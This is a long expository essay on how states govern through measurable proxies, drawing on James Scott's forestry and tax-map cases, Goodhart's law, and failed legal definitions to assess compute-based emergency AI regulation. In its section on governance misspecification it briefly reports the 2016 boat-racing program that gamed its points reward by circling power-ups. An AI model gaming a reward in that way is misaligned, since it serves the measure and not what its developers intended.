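# State legibility and the pull toward measurable proxies in emergency regulation

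## How states simplify what they govern

A government that had to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) within days would first have to decide what to measure. Its officials would need to determine which companies to regulate and which machines or products to restrict, using whatever figures they could get in that time. Some figures would be obtainable. The specialised chips that AI systems run on are physical goods with makers, buyers and locations. Engineers can calculate how much computation went into building a system, and a clerk can list the systems on sale. It is much harder to measure whether a system will behave as its makers intend, or what will happen once a hospital or an army uses it.

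James C. Scott (1936–2024), an American political scientist and anthropologist, wrote the best-known study of governing by such figures. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he used examples from forests, farms, villages and cities to argue that states reduce what they rule to simple, countable categories because distant officials can work with little else. He attributed some of the worst disasters of the twentieth century to powerful governments that mistook those categories for the whole of reality. Others have since applied the idea to AI, including the policy writer Dean Ball, who has used Scott's book to interpret rules based on computing power.

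Legibility, Scott's central term, is the condition of being recorded in simple, standard categories that a distant official can read and act on. For example, a tax office can identify a person by a surname in a register, but not by a nickname that only the neighbours use. Legibility usually depends on proxies. A proxy is something that a rule measures or names in place of something harder to measure, as when a law uses the age of eighteen to stand for maturity.

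An AI model is a program produced by training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers until the program's outputs score well on its developers' tests. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic in that process. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model, excluding those used to run it later; for the largest models, the total exceeds 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Deployment context means who uses a system, for what, and with which tools, permissions and safeguards, so the same model has a different deployment context when it drafts school letters than when it moves money for a bank. Emergency regulation means binding rules or orders that a government makes quickly in response to an event it sees as urgent, often by shortening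 its ordinary procedures.

### Timber tables

Scott opens his book with forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, and he returned to the story in *The Trouble with the View from Above*, the lead essay of a 2010 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound. The princes of these states drew income from their woodland, and their officials wanted to know how much a forest would yield each year. The officials reduced a forest to board feet of timber and cords of firewood. Villagers also fed its leaves to their animals, gathered nuts and fruit, cut twigs for bedding and fence posts, and took bark and roots for medicine and tanning. Little of this could be turned into revenue, and the officials left it out of their records.

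To measure the forest, foresters next marked out a sample plot, sorted its trees into five size classes and used the geometry of cones to estimate the timber in a typical tree of each class. In one method that Scott describes, assistants walked through the plot and tagged every tree with a nail whose colour marked its size class. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so the number left showed how many trees he had tagged. The foresters scaled up the results to the whole forest, added assumptions about growth, and drew up tables of the largest cut the forest could bear year after year.

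The foresters then began to change the forest they had so far only described. A mixed wood with trees of every age fits a table poorly, so they replaced it with Norway spruce or Scots pine, all of one age and in straight rows, and cleared the undergrowth. The new forest matched their tables, crews could tend it by a few simple rules, and merchants could buy uniform logs. It paid well for most of a century, and foresters around the world copied German methods.

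Scott argues that the first planted spruce did well because it grew in soil that the old mixed forest had built up. With the dead wood and undergrowth gone, along with most of the insects, birds and mammals, the new stands returned little to that soil. On his account, later generations of trees therefore had fewer nutrients, and storms and pests could sweep unchecked through stands of a single age and species. Scott takes his figure for the damage from the forester Richard Plochmann, whose short survey *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (Oregon State University, 1968) put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

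That figure does not hold up well as a general statement about German forests. The evidence for a decline goes back to a 1923 report on sickly second- and third-generation spruce in Saxony. Julian Evans, a British plantation specialist, reviewed the matter in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* and concluded that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. His 2001 working paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, *Biological Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, reports in its chapter *Evidence of productivity changes* that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem, and that European forests were generally growing faster than they had fifty years earlier. It attributes this partly to people no longer raking up fallen leaves and needles. Litter raking was a peasant custom, which complicates the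 claim that local use kept the forest healthy and the state's foresters ruined it.

The longest measurements support the same conclusion. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) draws on 36 spruce and 22 beech plots, all pure and even-aged, some surveyed since the 1870s. Spruce stands in 2000 added wood about 10 per cent faster than stands of the same age in 1960, and beech stands about 30 per cent faster. The researchers attribute this mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons. Extra warmth could be hiding some loss of soil fertility, so the plots do not prove that pure stands did no harm, but the faster growth is hard to reconcile with a steady fall of a fifth or more.

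Outside Germany, some plantations did lose yield. In South Australia, the second crop of radiata pine yielded about 30 per cent less than the first. In southern China, reports show that yields of Chinese fir fell by roughly 10 per cent after the first crop and by up to 40 per cent more after the second. In Swaziland, three successive crops of pine on the same ground showed no decline on most soils. Evans attributes much of the Australian loss to site clearing that removed organic matter and let grass invade. The decline disappeared after foresters there changed their methods, although they still grew the pine in single-species plantations. Good records of successive crops are scarce, and according to the FAO chapter, researchers mostly collected the older ones where somebody had already noticed a problem.

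Scott's other claim, that uniform forests are fragile, has more support. Pretzsch and colleagues left out plots damaged by storms or bark beetles, so their results are not evidence against it. *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends*, a more recent study of long-term plots across the continent, describes growth that remains above historic levels, though severe droughts increasingly interrupt it. Spruce has also died recently across large parts of Germany. For a report in *Science*, reproduced in part in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), the journalist Gabriel Popkin visited a couple near the town of Schwenda whose rows of spruce had become a bare slope of brambles within four years. The planters of 1800 could hardly have foreseen the climate change that triggered the dieback, but they had taken a risk by planting whole hillsides with one species.

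The corrected case is more useful than the original for thinking about regulation. Timber, which the foresters counted, held up much better than Scott believed. But their tables omitted the risk of losing an entire stand at once, which could grow for generations while the yield figures stayed good.

### The tax map

A cadastral map records the boundaries, area and owner of each parcel of land, and sometimes the quality of its soil, so that a treasury can tell whom to tax. Scott illustrates what such a map omits by imagining a village whose customs resemble those of many real ones. Families there have the right to farm certain strips during the main growing season, and every seven years the village redistributes the strips according to family size. After the harvest, the fields become common land where anyone may glean or graze animals. When a storm brings down a tree, the trunk belongs to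 the family that owned the tree, the branches go to the neighbours, and any poor family may take the leaves and twigs. The question of who owns a strip therefore has several true answers, but the map can record only one.

To collect tax, a state needs only one owner for each plot. Timothy Lee, a technology policy writer who took part in the Cato Unbound debate, remarked that colonial officials cared little whether their property lines matched the way people actually farmed, as long as someone paid. The difficulty starts when courts and officials treat the map as a full account of the land, because the law then makes the village conform to the map. Once a court recognises only the registered owner, a widow who gleaned after the harvest can no longer enforce her claim, and the owner may end up richer than custom ever made him.

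People can also respond to a count by changing the thing being counted. In the 1790s the French government began to tax houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside to get a fair idea of a building's size. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The treasury could make up the lost money by raising the rate, but according to Scott the effects on rural health lasted for more than a century. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people have a reason to influence it.

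### Local knowledge and the road to disaster

Villagers knew which trees gave good fodder and which family had fallen on hard times. Scott calls this kind of knowledge mētis, a Greek term for the cunning of Odysseus. It is practical, local knowledge that people gain by doing and that standard categories leave out. A captain can cross an ocean by general rules of navigation, but at the harbour mouth he hands the ship to a pilot who knows the local shoals and currents. Organisations that appear to run on written rules also rely on mētis. Scott reports that when Paris taxi drivers want to put pressure on the city, they sometimes obey every article of the traffic code, which brings traffic to a stop.

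Ignoring local knowledge usually causes waste and irritation, not famine. For a full-scale disaster Scott thought that four conditions had to come together:

- administrative simplification, of the kind found in the timber table and the tax map;
- high modernism, his name for a strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific lines;
- an authoritarian state that is able and willing to force the design on people;
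- a civil society too weak to resist.

Simplification gives planners the means to remake a society, and high modernism gives them the ambition to do it. Coercive power and a broken opposition let them continue even when the plan is visibly failing.

Tanzania in the 1970s is one of Scott's main examples. Between 1973 and 1976 Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million farmers and their families into new villages, where it could provide schools and clinics and also collect taxes. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist Brad DeLong's review of the book, summarises the consequences Scott described. Many families ended up on poor soil or too far from their fields to protect the crops, and crowding encouraged cholera and livestock disease. The damage would have been worse if peasants had not fled, smuggled and dragged their feet. Soviet collectivisation was deadlier. High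 estimates put the deaths at about ten million, and Scott thought these estimates had become more credible. The collective farms produced badly, but they let officials see the grain and take it, and Scott observed that by that standard Stalin had reason to call the policy a success.

Scott connected this to emergencies. War, revolution and economic collapse, he wrote, favor authoritarian planning because they invite governments to seize emergency powers and discredit the previous order. They also exhaust a population and make it more willing to accept a new design. His point concerns who holds power and who is left to object. He does not argue that a crisis makes officials prefer one kind of measure to another, so applying his work to hurried AI rules requires other support for that step. A democracy with courts, a press and wealthy companies ready to sue also lacks two of his four conditions,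 so his theory would predict an ill-fitting AI rule there more readily than a catastrophe of the Tanzanian kind.

He also did not think legibility was bad in itself, and one of his examples is an emergency in which it saves a life. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own. The local names work well until a driver is bleeding after a crash and an ambulance dispatcher has to ask which Durham Road. With the state's name, Route 77, the dispatcher knows which road is meant.

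### What the critics dispute

Some readers have taken Scott to be defending villagers against the state in general, and several critics reply that states that cannot see their people cannot help them either. DeLong's contribution to the Cato Unbound debate gives a Roman example. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landowners were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. One such landowner, Flavius Apion, had also headed the emperor's own bureaucracy. In a surviving letter, Anoup, a tenant of Apion's who was legally free, calls himself a slave and begs for mercy over a debt after his cattle have died. The countryside was illegible to Justinian, and Apion gained from this. In the same debate, the economist Donald Boudreaux added that American lenders can judge the credit of strangers because the state has given everyone a Social Security number.

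Scott conceded most of this. He answered that standardisation can bring great gains in wealth and freedom, and that the French Revolution's uniform citizen with equal rights was an emancipation, even though the same uniformity made mass conscription possible. In the book he had already credited the American disease-control agency's network of reporting hospitals with first detecting AIDS and Legionnaires' disease. He wanted critics to ask how much coercion a given standard involved. Hardly anyone is forced into a standardised language, while a state that assigns people to ethnic groups and governs them accordingly is near the other extreme. The objection therefore applies more to a popular version of Scott's argument than to his own. It still matters for AI, because a government that does not know who holds the computing power may, like Justinian, be unable to check private actors who know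 far more than it does.

A more damaging complaint concerns how Scott chose his cases. The political scientist David Laitin, who admired the book, wrote in 1999 that its evidence was selective and that an author with all of history to draw on can always find confirming examples. DeLong wondered why Scott began with German foresters rather than with England, where systematic experiment had taught farmers how to raise yields and sustain them. The cause of the failures Scott chose is also disputed. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, blamed the failure of collectivisation on bad incentives rather than neglect of local knowledge.

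Scott's focus on failures is reasonable for a book whose subtitle limits it to how *certain* schemes failed, just as a study of plane crashes need not include the flights that landed. Such cases can show how a measure fails. But an official who must choose a measure this week also needs to know how likely it is to fail, and estimating that requires cases in which governments acted on crude numbers and the result was good, or at least tolerable.

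DeLong also charged Scott with overlooking an intellectual predecessor, the economist Friedrich Hayek. Decades earlier, Hayek had argued that knowledge of particular circumstances is scattered among millions of people and that no planning board can collect it. In DeLong's view, Scott's best points are Hayek's, yet the book never cites "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the essay in which Hayek made the case most directly. The two arguments clearly resemble each other, but the political theorist Jacob Levy identified a difference in a letter to Cato Unbound. Hayek's planner fails because he lacks information, while Scott's planners rebuild the world so that they can get the information they want. They often succeed, as the foresters did when they planted trees to suit their tables.

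Henry Farrell, another political scientist, argued that long-distance markets work by sorting goods into standard grades, which destroys local knowledge just as a tax map does, so Scott's argument also counts against Hayek. Lee replied that standards in a market compete, so a bad grade for tomatoes gives somebody a reason to sell better tomatoes under a stricter one. Scott had less trust in large firms, which he thought simplify at least as ruthlessly as states. Lee's point still applies to regulation, because a number written into law has no competitor, and a wrong one stays in force until officials or legislators change it.

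Historians of forestry raise different objections. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, point out that German forests never came under central administration except under the Nazis and in communist East Germany. Before 1871 there was no single German state. They also describe a "forestry transition" in which the wooded area across much of Europe shrank under human pressure, then recovered after modern forestry arrived, early in the German states and Denmark and late in Britain and the Netherlands. Foresters have long used the earlier overuse to justify their profession, and Hölzl and Oosthoek are somewhat wary of that tradition, but an account of state forestry should still include the recovery. It should also include the fact that peasants had been losing their rights for centuries before the first yield tables. According to *Blinded by science* (2000), feudal lords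 gradually restricted access to common forests between the tenth and sixteenth centuries, and the resentment contributed to the German Peasants' War of 1524–25.

Foresters also disagreed with one another. By the 1880s some were warning that pure plantations in Germany brought disease and exhausted the soil. In the 1920s the Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman ridiculed plantations whose trees stood in line like soldiers, and he recommended mixed woods and methods fitted to each site. He wanted more timber, and he called his own approach the rational one. Scott described his account as abbreviated, and its broad outline still holds, since foresters did count timber and many planted to suit the count. But some foresters, like the villagers, knew what the tables left out, and these foresters had published it.

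### The argument carried over to AI

Applied to AI regulation in an emergency, Scott's account suggests an argument with four premises.

1. States act on simplified measures of what they govern.
2. Emergencies strengthen the preference for what officials can count at once.
3. In AI the countable things are chips, FLOP and models, while alignment and deployment context are not countable.
4. Rules built on chips, FLOP and models fail to secure alignment or safe deployment.

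If all four are true, a government that regulates AI in an emergency will control the wrong things and may believe it has dealt with the danger.

Scott's evidence supports the first premise, that states govern through simplified measures, well, and hardly anyone disputes it. The premise also holds for regulation that works. A speed limit is a simplified measure of careful driving, and it makes roads safer. Scott did not show the second premise, that emergencies strengthen the pull toward such measures. A frightened government might order a named company to withdraw a named product without counting anything, and the pull toward numbers would then be weaker than in ordinary times.

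The third premise separates what is easy to measure from what is hard to measure, though the difference may be one of degree. Testers can already measure some aspects of a model's conduct, well or badly, and chips and models are harder to count than they look when a company splits its work among many buildings or many versions of a model. The premise requires only that the gap between the two groups be large and lasting.

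The fourth is the most important. To be worth using, a proxy has to vary closely enough, and for long enough, with the thing it stands for. How closely depends on what the proxy is used for. If a rule uses training compute only to decide which companies inspectors should visit, a rough match is enough, because the inspectors can then look at the systems themselves. But a rough match could be dangerous if the rule treats every model below a certain number of FLOP as safe.

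The comparison with Scott's cases is also weaker in one respect. Nyerere's officials did harm by moving people, whereas the usual fear with AI is that officials will leave something dangerous alone because their measure did not detect it. That is closer to the forester who reads good yield figures for a stand of trees that the next drought will kill, and it can happen without an authoritarian state or a broken civil society. A fair assessment of a crude count also compares it with whatever else the government could have done in the same few days, which may have been nothing.

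## How a measure comes apart from its purpose

Rules based on chips, FLOP or models could fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Discussions often conflate legibility, proxies, Goodhart's law and badly specified rules.

Legibility concerns only what a state has on record, so a fact can be legible without being a target. Many countries register the colour of every car, which helps the police find stolen ones. Colour does not affect the tax on a car, so owners have no reason to repaint one to change the record. Many other facts that governments keep on file are not targets either.

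Anyone who uses a proxy assumes that one thing stands for another, and that assumption can become false even when everyone behaves honestly. Suppose a parliament puts a surtax on incomes above 100,000 a year to tax the rich. After thirty years of inflation, ordinary teachers earn that much. The threshold no longer separates the rich from everybody else, even though the tax office's figures are still correct and no teacher has cheated.

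Goodhart's law describes what happens when people act on a measure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure "for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people rely on a social statistic for decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts and the more it distorts what it was supposed to monitor. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently. The difference in their wording matters for regulation, because Campbell had in mind people who corrupt a number, whereas Goodhart's sentence also covers a central bank that breaks an economic pattern merely by using it to guide policy.

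A badly specified rule can fail from the day it is enacted, before anyone has had time to exploit it. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars and defined an autonomous vehicle so loosely that the definition included new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower one. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, describes the episode in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how legal rules miss their aims.

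### Four routes to failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the most widely used classification of these failures. In its model, a regulator has a goal, G, that it cannot observe directly and a metric, M, that it can. The regulator picks a cut-off, c, and permits only states of the world in which M is at least c. The paper then describes four ways in which M and G can diverge.

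They call the simplest one regressional. If M equals G plus random error, anyone who selects for a high M also selects for a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in designing artificial agents, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The players' skill will be less remarkable than their height. When G and the error both follow bell curves centred on zero, the best estimate of G for a score of m is m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)), where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a candidate who scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points above average on G. This effect occurs with every imperfect metric, but it is also the easiest to manage, because a regulator who knows roughly how noisy the metric is can discount for it.

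*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When the tail is long, the highest scores tend to come from enormous errors. Pushing the measure further may then be useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law, in the paper's terms) or harmful to it (the strong form).

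Extremal failure happens when selection moves the metric outside the range in which its link to the goal was observed. The regulator may have approximated a curve with a straight line that fitted well enough over ordinary values, or a different process may take over beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. An insurer who uses those readings will estimate damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate than plain noise because the change can be abrupt and the old data contain no sign of it.

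In causal failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a measure and its purpose. If a planner studies wind speeds and then covers a hillside with windmills, the windmills will slow the wind there and the original measurements will no longer describe the site, even if the planner understood the wind perfectly. A teacher who changes pupils' marks breaks the link in the crudest way. Coaching pupils in test-taking has a similar effect, because it raises their marks on two different tests and weakens the connection between either mark and everything else they know.

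The last route, adversarial failure, requires other people with their own aims. In a well-known story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly a legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras. The French peasants who avoided the door-and-window tax are another example.

When a proxy weakens, an official mostly needs to know whether anybody was trying to weaken it. Drift happens when a proxy weakens because the world changes, without anyone trying to evade the rule. Gaming happens when regulated parties weaken it by changing the number without changing what it stood for. Extremal failure is usually drift, as when a technology moves into a range nobody had studied. Causal failure is also drift, even though the regulator causes it, because the planner with the windmills has no rule to evade. Adversarial failure is gaming.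 Regressional error is present from the start, and either drift or gaming can enlarge it.

One company redesigns its software to save electricity and happens to fall below a legal limit on computing. A rival makes the same changes in order to fall below the limit. The two can look identical from outside until the regulator moves the limit. The first company then has no reason to react, but the second will redesign its software again.

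### Vehicles in the park

Laws have to put their proxies into words, and the wording can miss the law's purpose in two directions. Legal theorists usually explain this with an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park, which H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart used the rule to show that legal language has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. A car is plainly a vehicle, but people might disagree about a bicycle or a toy car.

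Fuller's counterexample was a military truck set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but he thought the rule did not forbid it, because the rule was never aimed at memorials. A review on the legal site Jotwell of Schauer's article gives the usual reply that a working truck does break the rule and that rules sometimes have results nobody wanted.

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer had named such results in 1991. A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it fails to apply to cases within it. Which fault the park's ban on vehicles has depends on what the park's managers wanted. If they wanted to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out electric cars. If they wanted quiet, it is under-inclusive because it lets anyone carry in a loudspeaker. Both faults can occur even when a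 rule's wording is unambiguous. It may be unclear whether a bicycle is a vehicle, but an electric car clearly is one and a loudspeaker clearly is not.

Schauer nevertheless defended such rules. Drivers can follow a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and the police can enforce it consistently, even though it forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. An instruction to "drive safely" would match the purpose perfectly, but everyone would have to work out for themselves what that requires. According to a National Academies study of speed limits, most drivers judge speed well, but a limit is worth having because some tolerate more risk and endanger others. Engineers often set the limit near the speed that 85 per cent of drivers already stay at or below.

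On this reasoning, a critic of a crude rule has to compare its mistakes with those people would make by applying its purpose directly, including a police officer stopping drivers he dislikes. A crude rule for AI could make many errors and still pass that test.

### Orbits and tape recorders

According to the LawAI article, governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The name comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI who wanted a program to win a boat-racing game rewarded it for points, because points were easier to track than its place in the race. The program learned to score more by circling endlessly through the same power-ups, while crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire. In this analogy, the points correspond to the wording of a law and winning the race corresponds to its purpose.

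Unlike the purpose of a boat race, which everyone agrees on, the purpose of a law is often disputed. Two of LawAI's historical cases are also less certain than its account suggests.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states not to "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". That same year, the Soviet Union was testing the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS), which would send a warhead into a low orbit and brake it out, generally before it had circled the Earth once. The warhead could avoid some American warning radars by flying low or by arriving from the south. LawAI treats this as a loophole. On its reading, an object is not in orbit until it has completed a circuit, so the words "in orbit" were too narrow and gave the Soviet Union a temporary advantage.

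The American defence secretary read the words similarly. In *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, McNamara (1967) told reporters that this was "a fractional orbit, not a full orbit", and so was not a violation. He also thought it a poor weapon, because it carried less than an ordinary missile and was much less accurate, and because a new radar the United States was bringing into service would restore about fifteen minutes of warning.

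Officials in McNamara's own government disagreed with his reasoning. The declassified White House file containing his transcript also includes a memorandum written the next day by Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council. Welsh pointed out that the treaty doesn't mention a full orbit. He considered a spacecraft to be in orbit once it had the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if somebody brought it down early. Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff replied that Welsh's point was interesting but technical. Keeny argued that there was no evidence the tests carried nuclear warheads, and that the treaty was meant to stop states from stationing bombs overhead as a peacetime threat. FOBS, like any other long-range missile, would carry its warhead only in a war.

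If Keeny was right, the wording did what its drafters wanted and was not under-inclusive. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* defends that conclusion, partly with a passage it attributes to McNamara, although the file shows that a staff member drafted the passage for possible use in the Senate. The essay also explains that the narrow reading suited Washington because the United States was planning missile defences whose own nuclear warheads would explode in space, which a broad reading might have made illegal. American officials therefore had a stake in the narrow reading when they recalled the treaty's purpose in November 1967, so their recollections are not impartial evidence.

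Probably no one gamed the treaty, either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, Moscow chose the word "fractional" so it could claim to respect the letter of the agreement. But The Space Review credits the term to the West and dates the start of Soviet development to 1962. The treaty had not been written by then, so engineers could not have designed the weapon around it, though their government could later use its text to defend the weapon.

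The repair was slow. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* lists "fractional orbital missiles" among the weapons the two countries agreed to ban in 1979, twelve years after the original treaty. Neither side ratified the new agreement, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, but both honoured it until 1986.

The other case is the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, and record companies feared that people would use them to make perfect copies of copies. The Act protected private home recording and, in return, required makers of "digital audio recording devices" to pay royalties and build in a system that blocked second-generation copies. The tape recorders never became popular. Diamond Multimedia then released the Rio, a portable player that stored an hour of music copied from a computer.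 The record companies sued Diamond and lost.

The appeals court held in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999) that the Act covered only machines that copied from a "digital musical recording", which meant an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them. The Rio copied from hard drives, which also contain programs. A lower court had warned that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, because any manufacturer could avoid it by passing music through a computer first. (LawAI attributes the phrase to the appeals court, which was quoting the lower court.) The appeals judges conceded that this might be true, but they thought Congress had created the loophole on purpose, since a Senate report had said that ordinary personal computers would fall outside the law.

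LawAI calls the Act a failure because the Senate wanted to stop serial copying. The judges found a different aim in the same Senate report, protecting consumers' right to record music for private use, and on that view the Rio was the kind of device the Act should allow. The Rio also could not pass its files to another machine, so it permitted less copying than a recorder fitted with the official system.

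Whichever purpose one prefers, the proxy weakened through drift, as people changed how they stored music for reasons other than escaping a royalty on tape recorders. In 1992 people kept their music on tapes and discs, but by 1999 many kept it on computers, which the definition did not cover. Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love with My Car* reports that a later court applied the same reasoning to the hard drives inside cars, so the definition did not cover those either.

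### A line that wears out

Both kinds of error can grow while a rule's size threshold stays fixed. In an invented example, 100 AI systems are in use, 10 of them dangerous, and a rule covers every system above a certain size. At first it covers 15 systems, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Two years later, 100 systems are again in use and the rule covers 40, of which 12 are dangerous. Another 18 dangerous systems fall below the threshold because developers have learned to get more capability from smaller systems. The rule now covers 28 systems that aren't dangerous, up from 6, and misses 18 that are, up from 1.

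| | At first | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Systems above the line | 15 | 40 |
| Dangerous systems above the line | 9 | 12 |
| Dangerous systems below the line | 1 | 18 |
| Share of dangerous systems caught | 9/10 = 90% | 12/30 = 40% |
| Share of caught systems that are dangerous | 9/15 = 60% | 12/40 = 30% |

The measure now catches a smaller share of dangerous systems, and a smaller share of the systems it catches are dangerous, so it has become both more under-inclusive and more over-inclusive. An agency could miss both changes. It now supervises 12 dangerous systems, up from 9, and might present this as progress in its annual report.

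After two years, the line no longer helps to identify dangerous systems. At first, 60 per cent of the systems above it were dangerous, against about 1 per cent of those below (1 of 85). Now the figure is 30 per cent above the line and 30 per cent below it (18 of 60). Inspectors who chose 40 systems at random would, on average, find just as many dangerous ones. Raising the line would release some of the 28 harmless systems but probably some dangerous ones too, while lowering it would catch some of the dangerous systems now missed but probably more harmless ones as well. If being above the line only means filling in a form, including the 28 harmless systems is a small burden, but the 18 that the rule misses are as dangerous as before.

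### What the usual remedies can do

Lawyers have several general remedies for proxies that no longer track their purpose, and the LawAI article recommends most of them. The evidence for each is weaker than its popularity suggests.

A purpose clause is the part of a law that states what the law is for. LawAI hopes that such clauses will keep officials from treating the proxy as an end in itself and will guide judges when the wording is unclear. They have influenced some important court decisions, but according to the article there is "little empirical evidence for or against" their effectiveness. They should help most when a case depends on the meaning of a word. For example, a clause saying that the park rule exists to protect pedestrians would let a judge allow Fuller's memorial truck. They help much less when a law sets a numerical limit, because a judge who knows that the law is aimed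 at dangerous systems still cannot rule that a system at half the limit is above it. A law may also have two purposes that point to opposite results, as in the Rio case.

Scheduled review has a mixed record. According to LawAI, American agencies often treat compulsory reviews as box-ticking. Reviews in some other countries often work well, and bodies such as the OECD still recommend them. Several AI laws already contain review clauses. In the invented example, a reviewer who studied only the regulated systems would find the 28 harmless ones but miss the 18 dangerous ones below the line, because their developers don't have to report anything. A useful review would have to test a sample of systems the rule doesn't cover, and reviewers would need legal authority and money to do so.

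Review also works better against drift than against gaming. Many governments raise their tax thresholds automatically with inflation, which solves the problem of the teachers and the surtax because statisticians can measure inflation and teachers do not control it. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, are less hopeful about AI, where developers now organise their work around public tests and audits. They argue that replacing a failing test with a better one helps, but leaves the regulator always catching up with a process that regulation helped to create.

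Legislators can also let an agency change the number without a new statute. In the United States, an agency must normally invite public comment on a new rule and then wait 30 days after publishing it before it takes effect, with exceptions for urgent cases. The Commerce Department has moved faster. After it restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia altered its products to comply and kept selling there. In October 2023 the department issued a new rule that covered the altered chips and took effect in less than a week. This is good evidence that delegated power lets officials act quickly once they have decided to, but weaker evidence that the new limit will hold. American officials raised an earlier limit on supercomputer exports six times between 1994 and 2000 without keeping it effective. An adjustable limit also gives every company near it a permanent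 reason to lobby.

The remaining option is to drop the proxy and write the purpose into law. The Sherman Act of 1890 does this for competition by declaring contracts in restraint of trade illegal. LawAI counts the Act as a success, and it has lasted. But judges needed decades to work out which restraints it forbids. For some practices they added simple rules of their own, such as a flat ban on price-fixing among competitors, so that they would not have to weigh the effects in each case.

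Broad wording has failed as well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which dates from 1984, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it made it a crime to share a password with a spouse or look at social media at work, and prosecutors charged several defendants over breaches of a website's terms or an employer's policy before the courts narrowed the law. LawAI blames badly chosen proxy terms, but it also says the law essentially prohibited "doing bad things with a computer", which is a very direct standard.

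Both statutes took years of litigation to become workable, and a government that has to act within days cannot wait that long. It could still order its inspectors to stop unsafe AI systems without defining "unsafe". The inspectors would then have to decide which systems to examine first, probably using whatever figures they already had.

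## Why an emergency might favour what can be counted

The argument's second premise is that emergencies strengthen officials' preference for what they can count immediately. Scott's remarks on war and collapse do not establish this, because they concern who gains power. Several mechanisms might establish it, but each supports the premise only if an emergency makes that mechanism stronger, since one that works equally well in normal times explains only why governments prefer numbers in general.

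### Figures already on file

The simplest reason is lack of time. To collect new data, a government has to define what it wants to know, oblige companies to report it and check their answers, which usually takes months. An official with four days has to use data somebody else has already collected, perhaps for another purpose. Within a week, a customs office that already records chip shipments can restrict them, but nobody could compile a register of what hospitals allow their AI systems to do.

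Governments also fall back on legal powers they already have. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), recount that when credit markets seized up in 2008, American officials "dusted off a 1932 statute" that let the Federal Reserve lend to failing firms. They argue that legislatures rarely pass laws to prepare for a crisis, because no group of legislators gains much by pushing for them, and that legislatures act too slowly once a crisis has begun.

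Government records can hold lists of names as well as numbers, however. A ministry that keeps a list of licensed laboratories can use that list in an emergency. To test whether officials rely on what is already on file, a researcher would check whether the categories in an emergency rule were in government records before the event, and whether officials used names where the records held names. If they chose a number even though a suitable list was available, something else was influencing them.

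### Numbers as protection against distrust

Officials may also use numbers to show that they are not acting arbitrarily. The historian Theodore Porter developed this explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and restated it in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), which calls quantification a "technology of distance". Members of a small group who trust one another can rely on each other's judgement, but outsiders cannot tell whether that judgement is honest, so they ask for figures and rules that give the same answer whoever applies them. On this account, heavy reliance on numbers is often a sign of weakness, because officials who are exposed to outside challenge have to give up discretion that more secure officials keep.

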